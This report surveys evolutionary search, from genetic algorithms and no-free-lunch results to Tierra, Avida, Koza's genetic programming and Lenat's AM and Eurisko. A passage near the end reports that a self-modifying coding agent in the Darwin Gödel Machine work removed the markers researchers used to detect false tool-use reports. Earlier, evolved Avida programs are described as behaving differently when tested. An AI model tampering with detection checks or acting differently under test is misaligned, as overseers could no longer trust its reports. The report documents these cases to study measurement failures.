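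This is about nine times faster than the hill climber, mainly because each new string tests all eight blocks at once, while a single flip tests only one. With N blocks, the speedup is roughly a factor of N. But the idealised algorithm is unrealistic because it uses advance information about which blocks are needed, while a real genetic algorithm can use only the total score.

In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest list what a real algorithm would need to approach the ideal. The population must be large enough, and selection slow enough, to keep both digits available at every position. But selection must be strong enough to preserve good blocks once they appear, and crossover must combine them quickly. These requirements conflict. For example, more mutation keeps the population varied but also breaks finished blocks.

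Mitchell and colleagues had some success balancing them on strings of 128 digits, using a larger population and smaller rewards for progress. The genetic algorithm completed four neighbouring blocks about twice as often as the hill climber, and much sooner. Neither method completed eight neighbouring blocks within a million evaluations. The advantage on four blocks is evidence that crossover can help, though the experimenters had adjusted both the problem and the algorithm to get it.

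Later theory supports a more limited version of the building-block idea. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (2014) points out that a mutation may complete one block while breaking another, leaving the score unchanged. A hill climber that accepts this change loses the broken block. A population can keep the strings from before and after the mutation, and crossover can then combine their completed blocks.

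### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible objectives. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that this result assumes finitely many candidates and possible scores, and gives equal weight to every way of assigning scores to candidates. The theorem also counts only tests of new candidates, so a method gets no penalty for retesting a candidate.

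For example, suppose there are three candidates, a, b and c, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objectives. Method A always tests a, then b, then c. Method B tests c first, then b if c scored 1 or a if c scored 0, and then the remaining candidate.

| Scores of a, b, c | Method A's results, in order | Method B's results, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
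| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both columns of results contain the same eight sequences in a different order. This would happen with any method, because the first candidate it tests scores 1 under exactly half of the objectives, whichever it tests next scores 1 under exactly half of the objectives that fit the first result, and so on. Each sequence of results therefore comes from exactly one objective, so any measure of success that depends only on the results has the same average for both methods. For example, seven of the objectives include a 1, and each method needs a total of 11 tests to find a 1 under each of them.

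The proof works because earlier results give no information about untested candidates, but in real problems they usually do. Suppose we know that the scores never fall from a to b to c, and that at least one of them is 1. Only three objectives remain: 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. Method B now always finds a 1 on its first test, while method A needs two tests on average.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the theorem holds for a set of equally likely objectives if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another objective in the set. In the example with three candidates, only 15 of the 255 possible sets have this property, and the proportion becomes negligible as the number of candidates grows. They also argue that the kinds of problem people want to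 solve are unlikely to have it.

The theorem therefore rules out the claim that one search method is better than another without any assumption about the problems. It does not show that hill climbing and genetic algorithms are equally good in practice, or that a general problem-solver is impossible. Almost all possible objectives are long lists of unrelated scores, but similar designs for a bridge or a circuit usually perform similarly, and search methods can exploit this.

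### Genetic programming

John Koza, a former student of Holland's, applied the genetic algorithm to computer programs. Friedberg's programs had been lists of instructions, each in a fixed location. Koza wrote programs as trees, in which every branch is a smaller program that produces a value. Crossover swaps a random branch of one parent with a random branch of the other, so the offspring are always valid programs.

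Suppose the task is to find a formula that fits measurements of x² + x + 3. One parent is (x × x) + 1 and the other is (x + 3) × 2. If crossover swaps the 1 in the first with the (x + 3) in the second, one child is (x × x) + (x + 3), which is correct. The other is 1 × 2, which is useless. A formula's fitness is how closely it fits the measurements, so selection can favour formulas that are only partly right.

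Koza's 1992 book applied the method to dozens of tasks, but his best-known results came from designing electrical circuits. One task was to design a filter that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones. Each program described how to build a circuit, and a simulator compared the circuit's output with the target at 101 frequencies. One evolved filter had essentially the design that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917.

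By 2003 Koza and his colleagues had counted 36 results that they called human-competitive, meaning that they met criteria such as matching a patented invention or being publishable on their merits. Twenty-one duplicated or infringed earlier patents, and two were new inventions that the team considered patentable. These results were much more impressive than the simple tasks that Friedberg's and Fogel's programs had learned. But in each case people had chosen the components, written the simulator and defined what counted as a good circuit, so the search space already contained a lot of engineering knowledge.

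Evolutionary search needed a lot of computing. Koza began on a single machine in the late 1980s, and by 2000 was using a cluster of 1,000 Pentium processors that was about 14,000 times faster. Some runs on it lasted about four weeks. His team observed that their results had moved from toy problems to patentable inventions as computing increased in roughly tenfold steps. They took this as a good sign, since computers were getting cheaper, but each further step might need ten times as much computing as the last.

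Evolved programs also tended to grow without getting better, which researchers call *bloat*. Adding a branch such as x − x to a formula doesn't change its value, and far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. Useless code can also protect a program from crossover. If 90 per cent of a tree has no effect, most random cuts fall in the useless part, and the offspring often behave just like their parents. Such programs survive well, but breeding from them nearly stops the search. To limit bloat, Koza capped the depth of his trees, and others subtracted points for size.

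Simpler methods could also solve many of the problems that genetic programming was known for solving. Una-May O'Reilly and Franz Oppacher reported in 1994 that hill climbing or simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts worse candidates, had worked on every genetic programming problem they had tried. Kevin Lang found in 1995 that hill climbing beat genetic search at building small logic circuits, one of Koza's tasks. Koza circulated a reply disputing the comparison.

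In 1997 Peter Angeline tested whether crossover was combining useful parts by comparing it with a version in which each parent exchanged a branch with a newly generated random program. The random programs had not been through selection, so they contained no evolved building blocks. This version did about as well as normal crossover on the problems he tried, so crossover in these runs seems to have acted mostly as a large mutation. It changed programs without regard to what the code did, unlike the language models that researchers now use to mutate programs.

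Koza's circuits are still just as useful. But his results mainly support searching trees of well-chosen components with a lot of computing power, and are much weaker evidence that populations and crossover were essential.

### How fast can selection add information?

Living things still seem to gain something from sexual recombination, since so many of them use it. One way to estimate the gain is to calculate how many bits of information selection can add to a species' genes in each generation. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options. Bits can also measure optimisation in general, but here they measure only the information a population's genes have gained.

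In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit of information per generation. Roughly, if half of all offspring survive to breed, selection has made one two-way choice, which provides one bit for all the genes under selection to share. He also argued that copying errors limit how much information selection can maintain, and put the limit for human DNA at about 25 megabytes.

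The physicist David MacKay had already reached a different answer for populations that recombine their genes, and he included it in his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. If offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, the gain per generation can be proportional to the square root of G.

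The square root comes from the spread in fitness among offspring. If each position is independently good or bad with equal chance, the number of good positions among G positions has a standard deviation of √G / 2, which is 50 when G is 10,000. The fitter half of any bell-shaped distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the first round of selection adds about 40 good positions. Selection also narrows the spread, but recombination restores most of it by reshuffling the survivors' genes. MacKay's formula accounts for this and gives a steady gain of about 0.31 × √G good positions per generation near the start, or 31 in this example.

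At that rate, which falls as the population approaches perfection, all 10,000 positions are good after about 250 generations. Mutation alone would need thousands. Killing half of the offspring can have such a large effect because recombination puts many bad genes together in some individuals and many good ones in others, so one death can remove many bad genes. Without recombination, two helpful mutations that arise in different lineages cannot come together, and one lineage usually replaces the other.

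MacKay's result depends on generous assumptions. Each position must contribute to fitness separately. The population must already contain both versions of each gene and be large enough not to lose the good ones by chance. Genes must reshuffle freely, whereas long stretches of real chromosomes are inherited together. Selection must depend strictly on fitness, though in nature many deaths are due to luck.

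Readers pointed out MacKay's result to Yudkowsky, who wrote a simulation to test it. His program did not reproduce the square-root growth. He later acknowledged that simulations did not support his own mathematical argument either, but he still thought it likely that evolution has some limit of this kind. One bit per generation is therefore a reasonable estimate for MacKay's population without recombination, but not a general law of natural selection.

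MacKay's model is also the counting-ones problem from the start of this report, which a hill climber solves easily. Starting with half of 10,000 digits correct, the hill climber needs about 91,000 tests on average. A recombining population of 1,000 that produces 2,000 offspring per generation for 250 generations needs 500,000. Recombination saves generations, which is a great advantage to a species whose members all live and die at the same time. A programmer with one processor has to run the tests one after another, so the hill climber is faster.

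## What did simulated evolution produce, and what did it exploit?

Nobody knows how to measure how close a program is to general intelligence, unlike the number of ones in a string, which is easy to count. Natural selection produced intelligence without such a measure. In the 1990s several researchers built artificial worlds in which programs or creatures competed to reproduce, hoping that complexity would build up as it had on Earth. Some set their creatures simple tasks, and others set none.

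### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to start something like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he argued that selection by criteria a programmer fixes in advance can never be as creative as natural selection. His simulated world, Tierra, therefore has no scoring function. Its inhabitants are self-copying programs, which succeed by leaving copies before they die.

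Almost any random change to an ordinary machine-code program breaks it, so Ray designed a more forgiving language. It has only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses. Instead, a jump instruction carries a short pattern, such as 0001, and the program continues from the nearest opposite pattern, 1110.

Ray put a single program of 80 instructions into a memory with room for 60,000. Its descendants soon filled 80 per cent of the memory, and a routine called the reaper then began to delete programs, mainly the oldest and those that had caused the most errors. Random bit flips supplied the mutations. A program could not overwrite its neighbours, but it could read and run their code. Several new kinds of program evolved:

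- **Parasites (45 instructions).** The original program marked its end with the pattern 1110 and its copying routine with 1100. When one flipped bit turned the second pattern into the first, the program mistook the start of its copying routine for its own end. Its offspring lacked the routine, but could still reproduce by running a neighbour's.
- **Immune hosts (79 instructions).** The first parasites died out when Ray placed them among these programs.
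- **New parasites (51 instructions).** At least one of these could live off the immune hosts.
- **Hyper-parasites (80 instructions).** When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.
- **Social programs (61 instructions).** These were shorter because each relied on a similar neighbour to pass control to it, so they could reproduce only in groups.
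- **Cheaters (27 instructions).** These sat between two social programs and captured control as it passed.

Ray had expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. This is good evidence that selection can produce unplanned strategies without a stated objective. But Ray had written the first self-copying program himself, and parasites could evolve only because he had let programs run one another's code.

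### Virtual creatures and an artificial brain

*Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes how Karl Sims evolved creatures to perform explicit tasks. Each creature is a set of connected blocks in a simulated physical world, with a small neural network that controls the forces at its joints. The body and the network evolve together. A shared genetic graph encodes both, and one node can describe a part that occurs several times, so a single mutation can change several limbs at once.

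Sims tested several hundred creatures at a time on a supercomputer and bred from the most successful. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows the results of separate runs in which he selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, or competing for control of a green cube. Many of the creatures' movements look lifelike. But each run produced a specialist, and the method had no way to build a swimmer's abilities into a more general animal.

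In 1993 Hugo de Garis began the CAM-Brain project at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Its neural circuits grew inside a *cellular automaton*, a grid in which each cell changes state according to the states of its neighbours. A 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, reports circuits containing 10 million neurons and predicts that the project will reach its target on time.

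De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe the project's special hardware, which could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second by growing and testing tens of thousands of candidates. It could hold up to 32,000 modules, or 40 million neurons. That was 4 per cent of the billion neurons that de Garis, by 1999, was calling the "original aim". The bibliography site researchr lists papers from 2000 whose titles refer to a brain of 75 million neurons. De Garis moved that year to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that went bankrupt in 2001, and nobody completed the billion-neuron brain.

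Even if the machine had worked, people would still have had to do most of the design, specifying what each module should do and how the modules should connect. At ten specifications a day, one person would need almost nine years to specify 32,000 modules. De Garis had greatly sped up the search for each module, but he had no comparable way to find out which modules a brain needs.

### Stepping stones in Avida

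In 1993, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology. Like Tierra, it contains self-copying programs, but experimenters can reward a program with extra processor time for performing a calculation. This lets them test how a complex ability evolves.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied a function called EQU in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program must apply NAND at least five times to compute EQU, and must also move the data to the right places. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

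Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any logical function. Of its instructions, 35 did nothing. In the main experiment the researchers rewarded nine functions, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND that a function required. The simplest functions doubled a program's supply of processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then repeated the experiment without some of the rewards.

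| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The simpler functions were evidently stepping stones to EQU. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more distinct programs on average, about 21 million against 12 million, so rewarding the simpler functions did not help by giving populations more chances. Both numbers are tiny beside the roughly 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions. The fifty failures make it unlikely that a population rewarded only for EQU had more than about a 6 per cent chance of evolving it, though they do not prove that it could never happen.

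No single simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. The researchers removed each simpler function and each pair of them in turn, which gave 36 environments, and EQU evolved at least once in every one. A population could reach EQU by many routes, but it needed enough rewards along one of them.

Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The program that first performed EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions, so most of the instructions EQU needed were already there before the last mutation.

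The mutation just before EQU appeared had broken one of the simpler functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU stopped working. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. A strict hill climber would have rejected these mutations. In Avida, a damaged program can still reproduce slowly, so its descendants may acquire the mutation that makes the damage useful.

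The experiment supports Minsky's view that a learning machine needs a graded series of problems. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates. That is a good answer about biology. But people already knew which intermediate functions were suitable for EQU, while anyone who wants to evolve general intelligence still has to find suitable intermediate abilities to reward.

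### When the measure is easier than the task

Rewards also cause trouble when a candidate can earn them without doing what the experimenter wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers, including these four:

| Intended result | Measure | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk (Sims) | Average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults |
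| Creatures that jump (Krcah) | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | In some runs, tall towers that stood still |
| A repaired program for sorting numbers (GenProg) | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Software that stops a landing aircraft gently (Feldt) | Low simulated forces on the aircraft and pilot | Forces so large that the computer's number overflowed and recorded them as zero |

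Selection favours whatever raises the score, and an unwanted solution is often much easier to find than the intended one. A creature scored on speed can do well by being tall and falling over, which doesn't require the coordinated limbs that walking does. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

A better measure can still have a loophole. To get rid of the towers, Peter Krcah changed the objective to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored almost ten times as well as before. They had evolved a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air while falling head first. Krcah discovered this only when he watched them move.

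Ofria wanted to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they withstood mutations. After each mutation, the system tested the new program in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction in the main population still sped up. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs escaped deletion by evolving to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

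When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster in the main population. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the main population and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. Programs could evolve to evade the test without any goal of deceiving him, because the test deleted those that behaved the same way everywhere.

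Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such failures happen. But they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected. Lenat's Eurisko later turned out to have a similar weakness in how it rated its own rules.

### Thompson's circuit

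Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that did exactly what he had asked, but only under a narrow range of conditions. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved it on a real reconfigurable chip instead of in a simulation. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using 100 logic cells and no clock. A signal passes through each cell in a few billionths of a second, far too quickly for one cell to time either tone, and many people thought the task impossible.

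Thompson scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones, so even very small improvements raised its score. His earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed. After about 4,100 generations with the new measure, a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 found a circuit that made no visible errors. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

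The circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. A few of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors outside it.

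Thompson did not test the circuit on other chips in this experiment, though people often say it worked on only one. He moved it to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit in the final population was almost perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that selection would favour designs that worked on all of them.

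He had deliberately let evolution use any physical property of the chip, so the strange design was a success on his terms. An engineer would also want the circuit to work on a cold day, but selection cannot favour a property that never affects the score.

### Why did these worlds stop producing novelty?

The simplest explanation is that the experiments were too small. Ray's longest early run executed 2.86 billion instructions, about two days of computing on the larger machines he used. In the long runs where selection favoured neither small nor large programs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for hundreds of millions of executed instructions or more, then suddenly gave way to programs 400 to 800 instructions long. Ray never saw these later communities move to a substantially different range of sizes, though two died out. Longer runs might have produced another jump in size.

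More computation did not always help, however. In runs that favoured small programs, some Tierran lineages shrank to 22 instructions and needed only 146 steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the original program. Others reached local optima at 27 or 30 instructions and got no shorter even in much longer runs.

Tierra was also a very simple environment. Its only resources were processor time and uniform memory, so a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting other programs. The other programs made the environment more complex. Ray once started a community with 20 sizes of program and turned mutation off. Eight sizes survived without parasites, but 16, including the parasite, survived when he added one kind of parasite. A later paper on an experiment in Avida, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, likewise found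 that hosts evolved more complex functions when parasites evolved alongside them.

Avida's usual environment rewards nine functions. Once a program performs all of them, it can improve only by reproducing more efficiently. The line of descent that Lenski and colleagues traced reached this point at step 306 of 344.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman blamed the objective itself. Stanley had been breeding pictures on Picbreeder, a website where users choose which images will have offspring. While working from an alien face, he noticed that its eyes had begun to look like wheels, and he soon had a picture of a car. If he had been aiming for a car from the start, he would probably have rejected the face.

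This led to *novelty search*, which selects candidates for how much they differ from earlier ones rather than how close they are to a goal. Lehman and Stanley tested it in 2011 on simulated robots in a maze with many dead ends near the exit. Evolution solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs when robots were selected for finishing close to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when they were selected for finishing far from where earlier robots had finished. Robots had to move away from the exit before they could reach it, and selecting for closeness penalised that.

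Novelty search still depends on a person to decide which differences count. In a maze with walls, a robot can finish in only so many places, so one that keeps reaching new places will eventually find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could find endless new places outside, and the method lost most of its advantage. Tierra also counts against the idea that a fixed objective is the main obstacle, because it had no programmed objective and still stopped producing novelty.

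Selection can even suppress the mutations it depends on. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less often leaves more healthy offspring in the short run. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, another study using Avida, found that mutation rates evolved too low for long-term progress when programs had to get worse before they could get better.

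Recent work combines open-ended search with language models that write the new programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, describes coding agents that modify their own code. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents and sometimes builds on weaker ones. Its best score on a set of programming problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent, while a version that built only on the latest agent gained much less. As in earlier systems, one agent also exploited the measure used to score it. In an experiment meant to stop agents from falsely reporting tool use, it removed the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports.

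In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. Each new program had to defeat the earlier champions, so the objective kept getting harder. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before, but programs from separate runs also began to behave more alike. An objective that changes with the competition can evidently sustain improvement for longer, but it does not guarantee variety.

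The evidence best fits a combination of causes. A simulated world needs enough computation to explore it, a steady supply of new problems, and a way for evolution to solve each one by building on abilities that are already useful.

### What would it cost to repeat evolution?

If these worlds failed only because they were small, a large enough one might produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to simulate every nervous system that has existed on Earth:

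1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10^24 in total. Multiplying by ten to allow for other animals gives 10^25.
2. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that.
3. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than real time.

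With the very simple model, this comes to 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10^31 to 10^44. The top matches their most detailed models. The bottom looks about a thousand times too low, since the least demanding models they mention would still need about 10^34.

In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 floating-point operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have reached only about 10^31. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a direct simulation of evolution was far out of reach.

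An engineer could develop intelligence more efficiently than a direct simulation of evolution would. Natural selection acted largely on traits like disease resistance, and often selected against intelligence because brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding these inefficiencies could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow that range. The size of the reduction is therefore more uncertain than the original estimate.

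Their total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They argue that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably be more efficient than a copy of nature. But Sims's and Feldt's experiments show that selection in a simplified simulation may produce candidates that exploit its errors and are useless anywhere else.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She took the amount of computation all animals with nervous systems do each second, multiplied it by the time since such animals first appeared, and got a total of about 10^41 operations. This is close to the low end of the earlier estimate, 10^34 operations a second for a year, which comes to about 3 × 10^41 operations. Cotra gave the figure a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast and treated it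 as close to an upper limit on the computation needed.

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a large language model released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 200 trillion times less than Cotra's total. Training language models required human writing but not a rerun of evolution.

### Would one Earth be enough?

These estimates assume that a repeat of evolution would probably produce intelligence. Its success on Earth is weak evidence for this, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved (an *observation selection effect*). Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which intelligence evolves on most life-bearing planets and a universe in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution produced intelligence.

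The computation needed depends heavily on how often evolution succeeds. If it succeeds on one planet in a million, an engineer should expect to simulate about a million Earths, and Cotra's estimate rises from 10^41 operations to 10^47. If the chance is one in 10^1000, no computer will ever be large enough.

The strength of the objection depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one predicts ten billion civilisations while the other predicts one, all of equal size. The first then becomes ten billion times more probable than the second. This makes it very likely that intelligence evolves easily, but some philosophers find it hard to accept that this conclusion requires almost no evidence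 from biology.

The main alternative, the *self-sampling assumption*, is to reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. If someone would exist to ask the question under both hypotheses, the fact that we evolved does not favour either. We then need evidence that is not a precondition of our existence, such as the intelligence of octopuses and crows. Both evolved considerable problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, and we would exist even if they had not. This suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is not extraordinarily difficult.

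They provide much less evidence about the steps before that path begins, which all these animals share with us, or about the last step to human intelligence, which no other living lineage has taken. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, without the self-indication assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but the evidence rules out many of the ways it could have been hard. They thought the history of evolution should therefore make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

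## What happened when Eurisko rewrote its own rules?

In nearly all the evolutionary systems described so far, people chose the rules for making new candidates, and the search could at most adjust how often it used each one. In 1976 Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program meant to improve those rules as well. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could alter, test and score them in the same way.

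Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that searched for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. AM started well but then stopped finding good ones. Lenat initially thought AM only needed a way to discover new heuristics.

### How AM found the prime numbers

Most AI programs of the 1970s solved problems that people gave them. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), contrasts solving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with the much less well-defined reasoning that led someone to invent it. Lenat's program AM attempted the second kind. Its only aim was to work on tasks that its heuristics rated as interesting, and it had no theorem to prove.

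AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and knew nothing about numbers. Each concept was a *frame*, a kind of form with about 25 named blanks for its definition, its examples, its generalisations, its overall worth and so on. Most of the blanks were empty at first. AM filled them in by repeating three steps:

1. It took the task with the highest priority from a list called the *agenda*. A typical task was "find examples of sets".
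2. It ran the heuristics relevant to that task, out of a total of 242. These could fill in a blank, define a new concept or add new tasks to the agenda.
3. It stopped when the task had used up its share of time or memory, which was larger for tasks with a higher priority.

Every task came with a list of reasons for doing it, and each reason had a score. Apart from a scaling factor, the priority of a task was

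√(r₁² + r₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where each r is the score of one reason, and A, F and C are the worth of the action, the blank and the concept. Because of the square root, a second reason as good as the first raised the priority by about 41 per cent instead of doubling it.

*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes one of AM's heuristics, which was to take any interesting function of two inputs and give it the same input twice. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

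In the run that Lenat's thesis describes, AM defined the natural numbers in its 44th task and multiplication in its 57th. Reversing multiplication led it to the divisors of a number, and it then found the primes in three tasks:

- **Task 65:** AM looked for examples of divisors and found 26, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6.
- **Task 66:** One heuristic was to examine extreme cases, so AM collected numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were perfect squares.
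- **Task 67:** AM took the square roots of those 11 numbers and found that every root had exactly two divisors. It put the chance of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand, and raised the interest score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600.

While studying divisors, AM found the numbers that have exactly two, and the user typed in their name, primes. AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but printed a warning that this would probably be "cute but useless". The warning came from a heuristic that favoured conjectures connecting primes with multiplication or division, because AM had found primes through their divisors. AM could not prove any of its conjectures.

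In one run of about an hour, AM defined roughly 200 new concepts, about half of which were reasonable. It found no new mathematics on its own, but it led Lenat to study numbers with unusually many divisors, which the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had investigated about sixty years earlier.

Lenat's tests also showed that AM depended much more on which concepts it started with than on the exact scores of its concepts and tasks. When he gave all 115 starting concepts the same worth, AM made largely the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top twenty tasks slowed it about as much. When he removed the concept of equality, AM never reached numbers.

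AM's heuristics became less useful as it moved away from set theory. It had no heuristics about numbers, so it spent time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even.

### Turning the heuristics on themselves

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the cycle AM followed: gather examples, look for patterns, test them, and define new concepts that make the best conjectures shorter to state. For Eurisko, Lenat added two less frequent steps. The program should sometimes turn its experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, change its representation.

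Eurisko could then apply the same heuristics to mathematical concepts or to one another. One heuristic was roughly "if something is sometimes useful but sometimes just takes up a lot of time, try to find more specialised versions of it". The heuristic fitted its own description, so Eurisko applied it to itself. One useful result was a rule to look for extremely specialised versions of things that *usually* just take up time.

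*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes another case in more detail. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful, so Eurisko tried to make it more general. H12 applied only when several conditions were all true, and Eurisko changed "and" to "or" so that any one of them would be enough. The new version passed its first, quick test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Since most of these rules were probably too sweeping, Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept two of them, one in modified form.

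At first, Eurisko could not rewrite its own rules. Lenat began by applying AM's heuristics to one another, but the results were repeatedly terrible. He took several years to understand why the method had worked for mathematics but not for heuristics.

### Why small changes worked in mathematics

AM made many of its new concepts by editing short definitions in Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat had written it. The definition of a set of sets, put into English, was "s is a set, and every member of s is a set". Without understanding this definition, AM could replace "set" with "list" and get "s is a list, and every member of s is a list", which defines another sensible concept.

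Lenat called the share of new candidates that turn out to be useful the *hit rate*. AM's hit rate was high because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring the space of small Lisp programs, and that its success now looked "much more like a fluke".

Short definitions are easier to find because there are fewer of them. A language with twenty words has 8,000 possible three-word expressions and about ten trillion ten-word ones. If a useful idea takes three words, even a search with little guidance will probably find it. As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a smaller share of the new concepts were useful.

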